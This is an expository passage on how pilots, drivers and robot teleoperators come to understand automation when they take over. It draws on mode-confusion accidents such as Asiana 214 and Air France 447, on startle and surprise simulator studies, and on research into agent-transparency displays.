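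A controller that keeps the robot balanced may also hide how close it is to tipping over. The 35 kg robot with the 5 kg box stands still with its combined centre of mass 10.6 cm ahead of its ankles. If a new operator tells it to reach 20 cm further, the centre of mass moves to 13.1 cm, beyond its toes. A good controller would lean the robot back or reject the command. If it rejects the command without showing why, the operator won't know what is limiting the robot, just as the rescue worker didn't know that a safety mode was holding his robot back.

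## Accident investigations and pilot studies: mistaking what the automation is doing

Airline pilots have had the rescue worker's problem for decades. An airliner's autopilot has many modes, each with its own rules for controlling height, speed and direction, and pilots are sometimes wrong about which mode it is in, a mistake called mode confusion. This often leads to an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something the pilots did not expect or fails to do something they were counting on. A pilot in this position may understand the weather, the runway and the other traffic but misunderstand what the autopilot is doing, so looking out of the window for longer won't correct the mistake.

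*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) starts from the older idea of mode error, in which a person does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another, such as typing a password with the caps lock on. With early devices, being wrong about the mode mattered only when the person did something. Modern autopilots also change mode by themselves, for example on reaching a chosen altitude or to keep the aircraft's speed safe, so pilots can now get into trouble by doing nothing. They need what Sarter and Woods call mode awareness, the ability to keep track of the automation and anticipate what it will do.

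Earl Wiener, who studied early computerised cockpits, said that pilots most often asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing that and what it would do next. These questions closely match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but they are about the machine rather than the scene around it.

### What pilots did not know about their own aircraft

Sarter and Woods sent a survey to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots who had had trouble with the automation may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages could be too high for the airline as a whole.

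In one case that pilots described, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 ft instead of the planned 31,000 ft, but the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the flight computer. The aircraft later flew past the point where it should have started to descend. By the time the pilots worked out why and started the descent themselves, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

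Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a training simulator. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an observer noted what they did and asked questions in quiet moments.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 16 of 20 did not mention switching it off, so the throttles could have moved forward again |
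| Predict the mode messages during take-off | 5 of 20 named both of the important ones |
| Switch off the automatic approach mode | 7 of 20 knew no way to do it, and 7 more suggested at least one way that would fail |
| Notice the loss of the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway | Some took several minutes |

The glideslope result is the most surprising, because the pilots were looking directly at the display that showed the glideslope. When the signal failed, some of the display's markings disappeared. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing a marking is a poor way to warn someone.

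The experimenters did not measure how long the pilots took to notice, and had told them not to hurry, so the experiment is better evidence about knowledge than about speed. But it suggests that diagnosis can be slow partly because pilots do not always recall what they know when they need it. Three of the pilots who had left out the automatic throttle realised their mistake as soon as someone asked about it.

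Pilots are also poor judges of what they know. They showed more serious gaps in the simulator than the surveys had suggested, and one participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." In ordinary flying, pilots can avoid the modes they don't understand, so a gap may not matter for years.

### Air Inter 148: a descent four times too steep

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. French investigators studied the crash for 22 months before publishing the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

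The crew had planned to land on one runway but accepted another to avoid a delay. By then the aircraft was very close to the start of the new approach, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *Airbus A320-111*. Neither pilot knew the A320 well. The captain had flown it for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of an Airbus A320-111 on Mt Sainte-Odile*.

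*The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary by the German research group RVS, gives the figures for the descent. The aircraft began descending from 5,000 ft, 11 nautical miles from the Strasbourg radio beacon. It should have descended at about 800 ft/min but descended at 3,300 ft/min. Two nautical miles further on, where it should have been at 4,300 ft, it struck the mountain at 2,620 ft.

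The most likely explanation is that the crew entered the right number in the wrong mode. Pilots could specify a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner that showed both on the same display, so that 2.5 degrees and 2,500 ft/min looked almost identical. On the approach to Strasbourg, a drop of 700 ft over two nautical miles is an angle of 3.3 degrees. If the crew entered 3.3 for this angle while the system was in vertical-speed mode, the aircraft would have descended at 3,300 ft/min, as it did. The crew would have believed they had selected a normal descent.

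The match between the numbers is striking, but it isn't proof, and the investigators never established how the aircraft came to descend so fast. According to an extract on the Aviation Safety Network's website, they could not rule out a fault in the autopilot's control unit, although they thought the design of the controls could have contributed. Flight International reports that the design has since changed.

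At 3,300 ft/min, the aircraft took about 43 s to fall from 5,000 ft to the mountainside. After 10 s it was more than 400 ft lower than it would have been in a normal descent. The altimeter would have shown this, but it was dark, visibility was poor and the aircraft had no ground-proximity alarm. The crew did not stop the descent, so there is no response time to report.

### Asiana 214: a throttle that had stopped controlling the speed

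Flight recorders provide much more detail about the Boeing 777 that hit a seawall at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, killing three of its 291 passengers. The weather was clear. A captain new to the 777 was flying, with an instructor monitoring him and a third pilot observing.

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains how the confusion began. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has selected, which he had set to 3,000 ft shortly before in case he had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was well below that, so it started to climb.

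The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into "hold" mode, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control the speed. He believed the automatic throttle would start controlling the speed again as soon as he let go of the levers, and would never let the aircraft get too slow.

Albright, in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reproduces the NTSB's timeline. The table converts its main events to seconds before the impact.

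| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 84 | The pilot selects flight level change |
| 77 | The levers reach idle and "HOLD" appears on the display, with a green box round it for 10 s |
| 35 | The speed falls to 137 knots, the target for the approach |
| 27 | The speed falls below 132 knots, the reference speed for landing |
| 18 | The speed is about 120 knots, and the instructor notices (as he later recalled) |
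| 11 | An alarm sounds, at 114 knots |
| 7 | The instructor calls out "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | The speed reaches its lowest value, 103 knots |

The levers stayed at idle for 70 s. For the first 42 s, the pilots could see little wrong with the speed, because the aircraft had to slow down and lose height and was doing roughly what they expected. None of the three pilots noticed the clearest sign that the automation had changed mode, which was one word on a display.

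The wrong mode began to affect the speed 35 s before impact, when a working automatic throttle would have added power. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports NTSB investigator William Bramble's estimates that the instructor did not detect the low speed for about 17 s and the pilot flying did not detect it for at least 24 s. These times fit the table if Bramble counted from when the speed reached its target.

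Another 11 s passed between the instructor noticing and pushing the levers. He thought the automatic throttle might not be working, and each pilot believed that the other was responsible for abandoning the landing. Tests suggested that the aircraft would probably have avoided the ground if the crew had added power 11 s before the impact, so the instructor had about 7 s to act after he noticed. He acted too late for the engines to build up enough thrust.

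The pilots were busy, tired and checking other things. Bramble argues that people look where they expect to find something wrong, and this crew had no reason to suspect the speed if the automation was controlling it. As the aircraft slowed, the pilot had to pull harder on the control column, which might have alerted him. But he had not adjusted the trim, which relieves this force, so he was already pulling with 15 to 20 lb and the few extra pounds were easy to miss.

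The pilot told investigators he was "astonished" that the throttle had not maintained speed, according to FlightGlobal. Others made similar mistakes. One Asiana training captain predicted that the levers would move forward again after the pilot let go. A simulator instructor who had taught the airline's pilots since 2006 learned only in 2012 that hold mode gave no protection against low speed. The NTSB listed the system's complexity and its poor description in manuals and training among the contributing factors.

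Sarter and Woods describe another crew that found the problem with even less time left. Before a crash at Bangalore, a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was already within 200 ft of the one previously selected. This put the aircraft into a mode that kept the engines at idle. The crew discovered this 10 s before impact, too late to recover.

### What an accident record can prove

A flight recorder gives a more accurate sequence of events than memory does. The observer on Asiana 214 estimated that the aircraft had passed 200 ft five or ten seconds before the impact, but the actual time was 18 s. The other two pilots said that the instructor had switched off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turned his own back on. The recorder showed that he had switched off only one. If both had been off at the same time, the automatic throttle would have started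 controlling the speed again. Bramble estimates in ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash* that it would then have added power about 20 s before the impact.

The recorder shows when the speed fell to 120 knots, but not what the instructor understood. The claim that he noticed at that moment depends on his own account. How long he took to understand the situation is therefore less certain than a timeline in tenths of a second suggests.

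Hindsight also makes the important signs look more obvious than they were. Investigators know that "HOLD" was the word that mattered, but Albright points out that it was at the top of a display crowded with other information. The NTSB cites industry figures showing that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, although that decision looks extraordinary after a crash.

The most serious limitation of accident reports is that they leave out the pilots who noticed the problem in time. Other pilots may have put the same throttle into hold, seen the speed fall and added power within three seconds, leaving no accident to investigate. Accident reports therefore contain mostly the slowest responses, which takeover experiments tend to leave out. The Asiana record is good evidence that qualified pilots, sitting at the controls in clear weather, can take 17 s or more to notice that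 the automation isn't maintaining their speed, but it can't show how often this happens. It is also hard to separate mode confusion in a single accident from other causes of delay, such as the startle and surprise that may have affected the crew of Air France 447 in 2009.

### Drivers and the mode their car is in

A car has fewer modes than an airliner, but they can be just as hard to tell apart. A single car may offer both Level 2 and Level 3 automation, and the road looks the same through the windscreen in both. A driver who thinks the car is at Level 3 when it is at Level 2 may start reading, which leaves nobody watching the road, and she can't count on ten seconds' warning before she has to take over.

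A driver may also believe that the car is steering when it isn't. On a straight road, she might not find out for several seconds, just as the Asiana crew saw nothing wrong with the speed at first. On a bend she has much less time. If a car 1.8 m wide enters a bend with a radius of 1,000 m at 28 m/s, in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, and nobody turns the wheel, it reaches the edge of the lane after about 1.5 s. Attentive drivers in BMW's test around Phoenix began to correct a drift after 0.4 to 1.4 s. A driver who expects the car to follow the bend may well wait longer to see whether it does.

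The opposite mistake is to believe that the automation is off when it is still on. On the test track near Gothenburg, four drivers let go of the deactivation buttons too soon and had to press them again. A driver who didn't notice that she had let go too soon would think she was driving while the automation was still steering, and might turn the wheel against it.

UN Regulation No. 157 removes one source of confusion by banning automatic switches from Level 3 to a lower level of automation that still steers. But while the car gradually reduces its steering help, the driver may briefly be unsure how much of the steering she is doing.

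Ordinary takeover times don't capture these mistakes well, because most researchers start timing at a takeover request, and a driver who wrongly believes the car is steering may not have received one. Her delay begins when the automation stops, and most of it may pass before she realises she needs to respond.

### Taking over a robot in the middle of its plan

An operator who opens a stopped robot's camera feed can make the same kinds of mistake. The robot may have stopped because its software has stopped trying to proceed, it is waiting for something, or a person has paused it. All three look the same on camera, but a robot that is only waiting could start moving again while the operator studies the room.

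Many robots now run on a policy, a trained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands. The policy may send these commands in batches, so some may still be waiting to run when a person takes over. Suppose each batch lasts one second and the robot's hand is moving at 20 cm/s. If the operator takes control halfway through a batch and the robot finishes it anyway, the hand travels another 10 cm towards the policy's goal. The operator might think they caused the movement and try to correct it.

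Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, describe a takeover procedure that deals with this problem. Their system lets two people supervise 12 robots while the robots practise tasks and the software learns from the results. A floor operator walks among the robots and presses a key when one needs help, although a separate model can also request a takeover. A teleoperator then controls the robot remotely using virtual-reality equipment. The robot changes state in a fixed order:

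| State | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Policy control | Carries out the batches of movements that the policy sends |
| Standby | Deletes any movements left over from the policy and waits |
| Human control | Follows the teleoperator, once the stream of commands is synchronised |
| Reset | Stops and locks, so that the floor operator can safely rearrange the objects |

The standby state prevents the policy and the person from both moving the robot during the changeover. But if the teleoperator moves before the commands are synchronised, the robot stays still, and he might conclude that its arm has jammed. HELP also includes software that assists the teleoperator when his commands arrive late or get lost. This may make the work easier, but it could also make it harder for him to tell which of the robot's movements he commanded.

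An operator with full control still needs to know which frame of reference the controls use. "Forward" may mean the direction the robot's body is facing, the direction its hand is pointing, or away from the camera. If the hand has turned 90 degrees to the left, the same push on the controls could send it towards the far wall or into the lamp beside it, depending on the frame. The Air Inter crew probably faced a similar problem, in which one number had two meanings. An operator can check the frame with a small test movement, which takes a second or two, if the robot isn't holding or leaning on anything the movement could disturb.

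The teleoperator also has to know what the robot was doing. In one task that Zhai and colleagues discuss, the robot puts a test tube into a rack. A picture of the gripper holding a tube just above a hole doesn't show whether the robot is about to insert the tube or has just pulled it out. In HELP, the floor operator has been watching the robots and knows where the policy tends to fail. He also chooses when to call for help, so the teleoperator doesn't have to notice the problem himself.

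Zhai and colleagues measured how much the robots improved and reported success rates of 80% to 95% across four tasks, but these rates do not measure how quickly the teleoperator understood each scene. A robot in someone's home would probably have no trained colleague standing beside it. A display of the active mode could show its remote operator that the policy had stopped, but the operator would still need to find out what the policy had been doing.

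## Flight-simulator experiments on startle and surprise

A sudden alarm can cause startle, surprise or both. Aviation researchers use "startle" for the flinch and "surprise" for a person's reaction to discovering that they have misunderstood the situation. Startle could make a driver's first movement clumsy, while a surprised driver has to work out what is happening before she can choose the right response.

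### A reflex and a puzzle

Startle is a reflex to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, such as a pistol shot. According to *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (Landman, 2019), the first measurable responses begin 10 to 20 ms after the stimulus. The person blinks, tenses the face and neck, and stops what they were doing. They then look at whatever startled them. They calm down if it is harmless, but if it looks dangerous, stress keeps their heart rate up and makes it harder to concentrate on a plan.

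The startle reflex is brief, but fine movements can be impaired for much longer. Landman cites work from the 1960s and 1970s in which Thackray found that a startling stimulus disrupted pilots' tracking, a task that needs continuous small corrections, for at least 30 s. Thackray later put the disruption at 17 to 60 s for tasks that involve processing information.

Surprise is slower than startle. It begins when a person notices something that does not fit their understanding and cannot immediately explain it. Either reaction can occur without the other. Lightning in a thunderstorm can startle a pilot who expected it, and a display that quietly goes blank may puzzle a pilot without causing fright.

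Surprise seems to be more common than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites a count of 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle among aviation incident reports from 1994 to 2013. The ratio is only a rough guide, because pilots often use the two words interchangeably.

### How a wrong understanding delays the response

Landman and colleagues published a model of both reactions in 2017. Its central idea is the frame, a structure of knowledge that links what a person perceives, tells them what to expect and suggests what to do. Suppose a driver believes that her car is steering itself round a bend, but the automation has switched off. The model describes what happens in roughly these steps:

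1. She watches the road, interprets what she sees and decides to do nothing. Her frame, "the car is steering", guides all of this.
2. The car drifts towards the edge of the lane. She may miss a small drift, because people easily overlook faint signs of something they think unlikely.
3. The drift becomes too large to overlook, and she is surprised. If it also looks dangerous, it may startle her.
4. She tries to explain the drift. She may decide that she misjudged it and keep her frame, or add a detail to the frame, such as a gust of wind. Or she may replace it with a new one, "the automation is off".
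5. With the right frame, she knows that she has to steer. Without one, she can only react to each event as it comes.

Replacing a frame, which Landman calls reframing, is the hardest part. People tend to avoid concluding that their whole understanding is wrong. Stress makes reframing harder because it reduces working memory and draws attention to whatever seems most threatening. The model doesn't include estimates of how long any of this takes.

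Landman tested the influence of frames by misleading non-pilots about which way an aircraft was tilting. In one experiment they flew a simulator, and in another they sat in a real aircraft with their eyes closed while its motion misled them. They then had to level the wings using the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the tilt. Some misread it and rolled the wrong way. They did so too quickly for Landman to blame startle or confusion, so a wrong frame can produce a fast response. Some of them took a considerable time to correct the mistake.

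### Emergencies that pilots did not expect

Casner and colleagues (2013) gave pilots familiar emergencies at unexpected moments. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) reports that these pilots took longer to respond and had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned. But Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

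Landman and colleagues included such a check in their experiment. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The recommended procedure is to lower the nose first and then level the wings. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and half the pilots had the expected stall first. A tailwind caused the stall each time by cutting the airspeed by 75 knots in 5 s.

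The researchers told the pilots that the expected stall would come when they crossed a landmark. Before the unexpected stall, the researchers said they were about to test an illusion of movement. This stall began just before the landmark, while the pilots were looking down at a scale beside the throttle to rate how sick they felt.

The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall was unexpected, even though they had practised it shortly before. Their heart rate responses to the two stalls did not differ significantly, which suggests that extra stress was not the main reason. Having to look away from the instruments may have contributed. This makes the experiment more like a takeover by a driver who is reading, but it also makes the effect of surprise harder to isolate.

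All 20 pilots also levelled the wings too early, whether or not they expected the stall. Advance notice did not overcome this intuitive response.

Martin and colleagues focused on startle. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) describes accidents in which pilots responded badly to a sudden emergency or failed to respond in time. In *The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events*, the team examined one case in which the automatic throttle had cut the engines to idle. The captain took over but left them at idle for another 9 s, and the crew could not recover from the stall that followed. The team wrote only that startle "may have contributed", and an accident record of this kind cannot establish more than that.

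In June 2012, they had 18 pilots each fly two instrument approaches in an airline simulator. Landman and colleagues cite the team's work as evidence that pilots respond later when a startling stimulus accompanies an event. But Landman's group objects that the work did not require pilots to react to a surprising event, so it does not show how long reframing takes.

### Measuring the two reactions separately

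Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios in a moving simulator. While flying, they heard a number every 2.5 s and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Afterwards they rated how startled and surprised they had been, from 1 to 5. The table compares six of the scenarios. The last column shows how much more slowly pilots responded to the numbers than in a test on the runway.

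| Event | Startle | Surprise | Added reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 s |
| Cargo slides backwards | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.33 s |
| False stall alarm | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 s |
| Main display goes blank | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 s |
| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 s |
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 s |

The lightning strike startled pilots most but slowed them no more on the number task than a normal take-off did. The engine failure and the sliding cargo, which forced pilots to fight for control of the aircraft, slowed them most. That effect lasted for all 28 s of the task, whereas the effect of the lightning strike faded quickly.

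When the researchers allowed for differences between the events and between the pilots, each extra point on the startle scale still went with a reaction 49 ms slower. Going from 1 to 5 would therefore add about 0.2 s, in which a car at 28 m/s travels 5.5 m. Surprise had no clear effect of its own.

That does not mean pilots get over surprise quickly, because the number task measured their spare attention. They could sort odd numbers from even ones without knowing why the display had gone blank. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their events were too simple to require much reframing. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that in another simulator study, of training for startle, identifying the problem was the strongest factor in whether crews handled a high-altitude emergency successfully.

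### Practising with unpredictable failures

Pilots often know in advance which emergencies a training session will contain, so they practise the response without having to work out what is wrong. Landman's thesis describes an experiment that tested whether less predictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots practised 14 runs with a failed engine or rudder in a simulated propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them.

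Ten of them knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and their runs were nearly identical. The other ten at first knew only that something would fail, and their failures came in a mixed order with varying winds and timing. The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice.

All the pilots then faced a new combination of faults. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. More of the pilots whose practice had been unpredictable managed to land.

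The pilots did no better in a separate test with a faulty speed indicator, which was unrelated to what they had practised. They had apparently learned more about flying with uneven engine power but had not become better at handling surprises in general. If the same holds for drivers, surprise drills with a blocked lane might not help much when the automation fails on a bend.

### Routines that make people pause

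Pilots cannot rehearse every possible failure, so researchers have also tested short routines that pilots could use after any of them. One of Landman's experiments used a four-step checklist in which the pilot deliberately relaxes, calls out the basic flight readings, describes the problem and makes a plan. Twelve pilots trained with the checklist and twelve without it, and all 24 then flew four startling and surprising scenarios.

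The pilots with the checklist planned ahead better and made better long-term decisions, but their immediate responses were worse. Landman attributes the worse responses to pilots who tended to start the checklist before they had dealt with the most urgent problem. The routine helped with understanding but worsened responses in the first few seconds, which matter most in an urgent takeover.

An airline devised a simpler routine for pilots who felt overwhelmed. They were to turn their heads slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot, which was meant to give them an overview and stop them from acting too soon. Very few pilots used the routine in the simulator scenario that followed, and pilots had a low opinion of it, but this does not show that it fails when used. Landman points out that the two methods also differed in how thoroughly the pilots learned and practised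 them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. It is the accident people most often associate with startle. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the last minutes of the flight from its recorders.

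The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 ft at night, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | One co-pilot says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 5 | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
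| 31 | The speed display on the left side works again |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the co-pilot selects full power but keeps raising the nose |
| 97 | The captain returns |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The co-pilot took control almost at once, which is an excellent takeover time by the usual measure. The aircraft had been flying level and needed only gentle corrections, but it climbed to about 38,000 ft, lost speed and stalled.

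Neither co-pilot connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither ever mentioned the stall warning. BEA thinks the pilot at the controls may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. He said he had the impression they "have speed", and he may have taken the shaking caused by the stall for a sign of high speed. The stall warning stopped only because the speed readings had become invalid, and it came back on when he later responded correctly by lowering the nose.

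The investigators write that startle and emotional shock, along with a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, can explain why the first control movements were so large. They had to infer the part startle played, because the recorders captured those movements and the pilots' voices but nothing that would show a startle reflex.

Startle plausibly explains the co-pilot's first pull, but it does not explain his repeated pulls over the next minute well. BEA also finds the later pulls harder to understand. It suggests that he may have been preoccupied with keeping the wings level or may have been carrying out an earlier wish to climb, and it notes that a display at times showed commands to raise the nose. A wrong frame would account for more of what he did, though that is also an inference.

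The captain's return is especially relevant to people who arrive without knowing what has happened. He had been away for about ten minutes, and he came back 166 s before the impact to find the aircraft falling at about 10,000 ft/min. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and did not understand why. BEA considers that he could hardly have diagnosed the problem without having seen how it developed. He needed to question them about it, but the situation was too urgent, and he never identified the stall.

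His 166 s are not a fair measure of how long an experienced pilot needs to understand a scene, because the warnings he heard kept starting and stopping. Even a correct diagnosis might have come too late to save the aircraft. But the case shows that a pilot who arrives partway through an emergency may learn little from the instruments when the explanation is something that happened earlier.

### Drivers and remote operators

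None of these experiments tested people taking over a car or a robot, so applying the results to those situations is partly guesswork. The closest evidence on drivers comes from Zhang's team, which found that drivers take over sooner when they can anticipate the request. That finding does not isolate the effect of startle or surprise, because drivers who expect a request can also prepare for it, for example by putting down a phone.

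Drivers probably startle much as pilots do, because they feel the car move and could be hurt. Some participants in BMW's test around Phoenix may have steered too hard against a sudden drift because they were startled, but the steering data alone cannot show whether they were.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people in laboratories may recover quickly from startle because they don't feel threatened. The same could be true of a remote operator, who sits safely at a desk, though the operator might still be frightened for a pedestrian in front of the car or be startled when a robot falls over.

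The operator can still be surprised even when he is safe. If the robot asks for help and wrongly reports a cable as the cause, he may keep looking for a cable when the real cause is a jammed wheel. With no explanation, he has no wrong frame to give up, but he has to form his first one. The flight-simulator experiments did not measure how long that takes, because the pilots were already flying the aircraft when something went wrong.

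Pause routines should suit him better than they suit drivers, as long as the robot has stopped safely. The driver in the earlier example had 7 s to avoid a stationary car. If she spent 5 s on a routine, she would have a quarter of a second left before she had to brake hard.

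## Displays and briefings that help an operator understand sooner

When an operator connects to a stopped robot, the robot's software has usually recorded its task, the last command it carried out and which motor stopped. Without this information, the operator has to work it out from the camera picture. A display or short briefing could save time, but it could also distract or mislead the operator.

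### Agent transparency

Researchers use "agent" to mean software that plans or acts with some independence. Agent transparency is the degree to which an agent shows its operator what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides transparency into three levels, based partly on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The table's last column applies these levels to a robot stuck in a room.

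| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's state, goal and proposed action | The robot is taking a mug to the kitchen and plans to reverse |
| 2 | Its reasons and the limits it is working within | The left wheel won't turn, and a wall blocks the way forward |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Reversing will probably free the wheel, but the rear camera is blocked |

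In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues think an operator may not need all three levels of transparency. An operator short of time might decide well enough from the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons. This would suit an urgent takeover, but Bhaskara (2017) points out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that the idea was untested.

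Chen and colleagues want transparency to help operators accept a system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, not to increase trust overall. A display that reveals a weakness should therefore lower trust. To test this fairly, an experiment has to include bad advice.

### Choosing between plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles through simulated missions. For each mission, an agent offered a preferred plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of agent transparency. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intentions.

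At the lowest level, participants saw only the basic plan. The middle level added the agent's reasoning, such as how the vehicles' speed and capabilities had affected its choice. The highest level added the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. The table uses figures from Bhaskara's review, and the first row is calculated from the differences reported there.

| What participants saw | Accepted the preferred plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
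|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Five of every eight plans were good and three were bad. Participants chose correctly about 68% of the time at the lowest level of information and 86% at the highest, with no increase in decision time or workload. Better decisions in the same time are useful to a remote operator, although this isn't the same as understanding sooner. Even with all the information, participants followed 19% of the bad plans.

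Later experiments with unmanned vehicles support the main result. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people given more information used the automation more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. Telling them whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not make them more accurate. Showing uncertainty did help in Mercado's experiment, but that display was more specific. An operator who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" knows what to check, which isn't clear from a general confidence rating.

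Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested extra information with and without a recommendation. The information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although they had expected it to help most without one. If this also applies to stopped robots, a page of sensor readings may be of little use to a new operator unless it comes with a proposed action.

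Operators could also choose how much information they see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that this choice made people no more accurate than a fixed setting did. The 73 students in their first experiment had 150 missions in which to learn what they needed. Someone who has just joined an unfamiliar scene is probably in a worse position to choose.

### What the reviews found

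van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. Transparency tended to improve decisions about whether to accept an agent's proposals, and no experiment found that it made those decisions less accurate. Workload rose in only two experiments. The results for speed were less consistent. Among the experiments in which people responded to proposals, transparency made people faster in two, slower in one and neither in another.

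A separate meta-analysis, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, was less favourable. It combined ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. The displays and tasks varied so much that an average may mean little, so this doesn't show that transparency is useless. But it is a good reason not to expect every display that explains the automation to help.

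*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes the most relevant experiments, which were run with licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. In one, the operators reported better awareness when a spoken message said what equipment had failed and why, but not when it said only what had failed. These were self-ratings, with the weaknesses Endsley described, but the difference makes sense because knowing why equipment failed would help an operator choose a remedy.

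Operators also responded faster to faults when the information appeared beside the components it described. In another experiment, an agent started up the whole plant, and operators who had separate screens showing what it was doing detected fewer problems in the plant than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the screens drew attention away from the plant, or that watching both was too much. If the camera shows the stuck robot's jammed wheel, the display should therefore mark it on the picture the operator is already looking at.

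### When more information makes people less careful

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested how explanations affect complacency, here meaning accepting advice without checking it properly. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, and an agent sometimes suggested another route. In the first experiment, participants had little other information about the roads, and they accepted fewer bad suggestions when the agent gave its reason, such as dense fog ahead.

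Some participants also saw how old the report behind the suggestion was, for example one hour. This made them more complacent, and the benefit of seeing the reason largely disappeared. An hour-old report of fog may be out of date, and participants had no easy way to check. In the second experiment, people knew about both routes, and giving reasons had little effect. People given the ambiguous extra information again performed worse, and they also decided faster. A shorter decision time can therefore mean that people have stopped checking.

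In another experiment that Bhaskara reviewed, people guiding a team of soldiers and a robot spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more information. When they also saw predicted fuel use, they used more fuel than people who saw only the reasoning. In a third experiment, awareness scores were highest when the display showed predicted outcomes, and also showing uncertainty did not raise the scores further. A new operator probably needs a short list of facts that bear on the next decision, with the rest available on request.

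### Takeover displays for drivers

*Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) proposes a display that would act like a friendly co-driver. It would point out the objects that matter after the takeover, including hidden ones, and show where they are likely to go. It might also suggest which to check first, such as the car in front before the one approaching fast from behind. The car could track the driver's eyes to tell whether she had already looked at an object.

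This was a research plan, with no user test. Selecting the objects may also be hard when it matters most, since the car may have requested help because it can't interpret the scene.

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues had already tested simpler versions in a simulator experiment, *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*. Twenty-five drivers saw graphics laid over the road after a takeover request. One version highlighted a vehicle ahead, another coloured the lanes to show where it was safe to go, and a third used an arrow to recommend a manoeuvre. None of them clearly changed how soon drivers first reacted. But drivers chose correctly between braking and changing lanes more often with the coloured lanes or the arrow, a benefit that would not have shown up in takeover times.

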